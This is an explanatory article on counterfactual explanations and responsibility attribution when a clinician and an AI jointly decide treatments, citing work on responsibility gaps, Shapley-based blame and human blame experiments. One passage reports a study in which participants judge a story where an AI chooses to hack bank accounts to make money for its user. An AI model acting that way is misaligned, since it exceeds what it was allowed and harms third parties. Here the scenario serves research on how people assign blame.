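A lender can rerun its network on an altered application, but a clinician cannot go back and give a patient a different treatment. Suppose treatment A saves 50 of every 100 patients and treatment B saves 80, and a patient received A and died. If B saves everyone A would save plus 30 others, it would save 30 of the 50 who die under A, so this patient would have had a 60% chance of surviving with B. But B might instead save all 50 of them and fail only among patients A would have saved, in which case this patient's chance would have been 100%. A trial would find the same success rates in both cases.

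Triantafyllou and colleagues make two assumptions to obtain a single answer. They assume that the chance influences on different events are independent. This fails if, for example, the clinician reacts to an unrecorded symptom that also affects survival. They also assume noise monotonicity, which means that a hidden number determines how chance affects each event, and a higher number never moves the result down a fixed ranking. In the example, this means ranking patients from frail to tough, so that anyone tough enough to survive A would also survive B. The answer is then 60%. Noise monotonicity is compatible with any set of observed probabilities, so such data cannot refute it.

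In a test with six agents moving through a graph, where the researchers knew the true causal model, a wrong ranking could produce large errors. Reversing the correct ranking did little harm, as expected, because numbering the hidden values from the other end turns one ranking into the other. In the sepsis simulator, five other random rankings gave similar overall results. This gives more confidence in averages over thousands of actions than in the 82% for one patient.

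Another option is to consider many causal models at once. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) does this in a sepsis simulation with one decision-maker. It looks for a policy that changes at most k of the treatments the patient received, and tests it under an adversarially chosen model from a permitted set, which makes the explanation robust to uncertainty about the causal model itself. For one patient with a catastrophic outcome, more of the simulated alternatives ended with normal vital signs as k increased. With a clinician and an AI agent, the same approach would give a range for each one's share of the effect instead of an exact value.

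### Two refusals and no single cause

Suppose a hospital performs an operation only if both the AI and the clinician approve, and in this case both refuse. If either had approved, the other's refusal would still have prevented the operation. An explainer that changes one decision at a time therefore finds no cause. It must change both decisions together to find that the two refusals fully explain the outcome.

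One remedy is to look for a change in the patient's data that would satisfy both. Suppose the AI approves when the estimated risk of complications is below 4%, the clinician approves when it is below 3%, and this patient's risk is 5%. A risk of 3.5% is a valid counterfactual for the AI, and stays valid if the risk deviates by 0.4 percentage points, but the clinician would still refuse. A risk of 2.5% would satisfy both. This is similar to searching for advice that several disagreeing models all accept, except that the clinician's weights are unavailable.

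The answer also depends on whether the clinician sees the AI's decision first. If the clinician tends to follow it, changing the AI's refusal to an approval may change both decisions, which would make the refusal a cause after all. An explanation would miss this if it held the clinician's decision fixed instead of letting it change in response to the AI's.

### Who could have prevented the outcome

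Formal accounts of responsibility often start from a principle that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated in 1969: people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, interpret "could have done otherwise" as having had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Neither the clinician nor the agent had such a strategy, because neither could guarantee the operation alone, so there is a responsibility gap. But if both approve a harmful operation, both are responsible, because either could have stopped it.

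Naumov and Tao find the same asymmetry in the rule for launching American nuclear missiles. The president must authorise the launch, and two officers must then turn keys 12 feet apart at the same time. All three are responsible for a launch, but if the president withholds authorisation or an officer doesn't turn a key, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch. Requiring several approvals makes sense when acting is the main danger, but a patient who needs an operation is in danger if nobody acts.

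The responsibility gap remains even if the clinician and the AI decide in turn. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of American states where a board and the governor must both support clemency to stop an execution. If the board refuses, the governor cannot stop the execution. But the board could not have guaranteed clemency either, because the governor might have refused. The same happens if the AI decides first and the clinician second.

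A right to override closes the gap. The clinician in the sepsis simulator can impose any treatment, which makes them a "dictator" in Naumov and Tao's terms. Naumov and Tao prove that a yes-or-no decision has no gap exactly when, on every possible course of events, someone at some point has the power to settle the outcome alone. The proof assumes that everyone knows what has happened so far. They also prove, in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), that two parties who act in turn can rule out shared responsibility only if one of them is a dictator from the start.

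The clinician is then responsible for every treatment, including those they accepted because of a misleading recommendation. For decisions with incomplete information, Naumov and Tao therefore count people as responsible only if they also knew how to prevent the outcome. This is fairer to a clinician who cannot tell that an opaque recommendation is wrong, but it again leaves no one responsible. The clinician could have prevented the treatment but did not know that they should, and the AI could not have guaranteed any outcome.

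Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, ask instead who is responsible for the gap. Suppose both must approve, and the AI decides first and refuses. The AI bears second-order responsibility because its refusal created a situation in which nobody is responsible, whereas its approval would have made the clinician responsible for any refusal. With n parties who each act once in a known order, somebody is always responsible at some order up to n. This closes the gap formally, but here it assigns responsibility to a program. In their other paper, Jiang and Naumov suggest that responsibility for artificial agents' actions should probably pass to the agents' owners and manufacturers.

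With two parties who each make a yes-or-no choice, anyone can check a rule by listing four cases. Each further party doubles the number of cases, so a procedure with 30 sign-offs has about a billion. A rule has no gap if, for every bad combination of choices, some party had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever choices followed. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking this "for all, exists, for all" statement is Π₃-complete. Checking that two parties are never responsible at once requires only "for all, exists" and is Π₂-complete. Checking both properties together is also Π₂-complete, which makes it easier in theory than checking for gaps alone. Deciding whether responsibility up to order d closes every gap is Π_{2d+1}-complete. Researchers generally believe that all these problems are harder than certifying a piece of advice for one network.

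### A certified AI and an uncertified clinician

Now suppose the clinician has the final say and approves 90% of the operations the AI supports and 20% of those it opposes. The AI opposes a patient's operation, and the hospital explains that the AI would support the operation if the patient's blood pressure were ten points lower. A verifier proves that the AI would support it at every reading within three points of that lower value.

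When the patient reaches the target, the AI supports the operation, as the certificate guarantees. The certificate is correct for every patient, but it covers only the network's output, and the patient cares about the joint decision. The clinician approves the operation 90% of the time, so one in ten patients who follow the advice perfectly will still be refused.

If the certificate is only probabilistic and the AI supports the operation with probability q, the chance of approval is

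0.9q + 0.2(1 − q),

which is 86.5% for q = 0.95. The loss grows when a plan needs repeated agreement. If the clinician must accept the AI's recommendation in each of ten rounds, and does so independently 90% of the time, the pair will complete the plan as proposed in only 35% of cases.

The answer is slightly different for a question about the past, such as whether the clinician would have approved this patient's operation last month if the AI had supported it. If we assume noise monotonicity, we can rank 100 similar cases by how favourably the clinician views them. The clinician approves the top 20 when the AI opposes them and the top 90 when it supports them. This patient was refused when the AI opposed the operation, and so is among the lower 80. The clinician would have approved 70 of those 80 with the AI's support, which gives a probability of 87.5%. Without the assumption, the probability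 could be anywhere from 87.5% to 100%.

The average approval rate can also be wrong for patients who follow advice. Suppose six in seven of the cases that the AI supports are clear, and the clinician approves 95% of those but only 60% of borderline ones, so the overall rate is still 90%. A patient who has only just gained the AI's support is probably a borderline case, with a 60% chance of the clinician's approval. Advice with a larger margin may therefore improve the chance of the clinician's approval too, provided that the clinician and the AI agree on what makes a case clear.

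### Dividing responsibility by probability

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) allows for uncertain outcomes. It measures how much each party's strategy raises the probability of a bad outcome, assuming that anyone whose strategy is not fixed does their best to avoid that outcome. It then uses the Shapley value to divide the total among the parties.

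In their example, two cars approach an icy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If it had braked, car 1 would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6. The chance of a crash is 1 if neither brakes, 0.6 if only car 2 does, 0.2 if only car 1 does and 0.12 if both do. Car 1's responsibility is

½ (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.64,

and car 2's is 0.24. Car 1 bears more because its brakes were more likely to work. The total is 0.88 because even careful driving would have left a risk of 0.12.

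In the hospital example, the chance that the patient goes without the operation is 0.8 when the AI opposes it. That chance would fall to 0.1 if the AI changed its strategy to prevent this outcome, and to zero if the clinician did. Mu and Najib's method therefore gives the clinician a responsibility of 0.45 and the AI 0.35. Naumov and Tao's definition would assign all the responsibility to the clinician, who had the final say. When both must approve and both refuse, Mu and Najib's method gives each party half the responsibility, whereas Naumov and Tao's finds nobody responsible. The results differ because Mu and Najib's method measures how much a party's choice contributed to the outcome, while Naumov and Tao's tests whether that party could have guaranteed a better one.

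Mu and Najib prove that a program can check statements about these degrees of responsibility in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a moderate amount of memory, though possibly a great deal of time. They also consider agents who anticipate responsibility, each maximising

expected reward − λ · responsibility,

where λ is the weight it gives to responsibility. They report that finding stable combinations of strategies is in PSPACE too, for goals such as reaching a safe state. Their worked example of this is unreliable, however. Its formulas always give car 1 zero responsibility, even when neither car brakes, the case in which they had earlier calculated 0.64.

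### Whom people hold responsible

People's own judgements follow neither definition closely. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 participants. The experiments described a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, without showing which member had caused it. Participants held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person.

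The difference ranged from 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. It appeared whether participants judged someone else or imagined themselves in the role, so it outweighed the usual tendency to shift blame away from oneself. It also appeared when the mistake was a harmless filing error. The best explanation was that participants thought the AI had less autonomy. Neither beliefs about whether the AI had a mind nor a threat to participants' self-worth explained the effect. The researchers did not preregister the studies. The effect in the first study was smaller than it was designed to detect, but the later studies found larger effects.

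Autonomy can also shift responsibility towards the AI. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked about 160 people to judge a story in which an AI makes money for its user by hacking bank accounts. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Who made the choices | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
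|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose the hacking | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI chose both | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

When the user ordered the hacking, participants thought the loss was about as likely to have occurred without the AI as without the user. They still blamed the user far more, so a counterfactual explanation alone would not have told them whom to blame. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the human only carried out the AI's instruction, participants still rated the human as more of a cause than the AI. Mentioning the developer reduced the user's ratings but not the AI's.

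The two sets of results are compatible. Nyilasy and colleagues compared a person's responsibility alongside different teammates when the cause was unclear, while Carro and Lagnado compared a person with an AI when the story stated who had chosen what. The sepsis clinician's situation falls between these two, because the AI selects a treatment and the clinician can reject it. Neither paper tested this arrangement. Carro and Lagnado also cite a healthcare study in which people judged humans and AI systems similarly.

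These judgements could affect whether advice works. A clinician who expects extra blame for mistakes made alongside an AI may approve fewer of the operations the AI supports. If the approval rate falls from 90% to 80%, twice as many patients will follow certified advice and still be refused, even though the network has not changed.

### What a joint explanation must hold fixed

A robust explanation of the joint decision would have to name the version of the AI, the rule that combines the two decisions and the range of clinician behaviour it allows for. It could then carry a guarantee of the form

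P(approval | x′, h) ≥ p for every x′ in B and every h in H,

where B is the set of patient data that the advice tolerates and H is a set of ways in which the clinician might decide. Suppose a verifier has proved that the AI supports the operation throughout B, and every h in H approves at least 80% of supported cases at each point in B. The guarantee then holds with p = 0.8. It is weaker than a certificate for the network, but it concerns what the patient wants to know.

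A verifier can prove this for a model of the clinician, such as a table of approval rates or a small network, but it cannot prove that the real clinician is in H. Records can provide evidence of that, with a margin of error. If a clinician has approved 90 of 100 supported cases, the long-run rate is probably between 83% and 94%. The records also have to cover borderline cases, and they become outdated if the clinician's trust in the AI changes. In Triantafyllou and colleagues' graph test, estimates of agent-specific effects remained fairly accurate when the assumed probabilities of the agents' random moves were off by up to 0.05, but real clinicians may well differ from their models by more than that.

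Making the clinician more predictable would strengthen the guarantee but could defeat the purpose of the review. If the clinician approved everything the AI supported, a certificate for the network would cover the joint decision completely, but nobody would catch the AI's mistakes. Some of the 10% of refusals may protect patients.

A hospital could instead ask the clinician to review the advice before the patient receives it. The clinician would agree to approve the operation if the patient reaches the target and nothing else important has changed. They could still object to the AI's reasoning, but before the patient had spent months following the advice.
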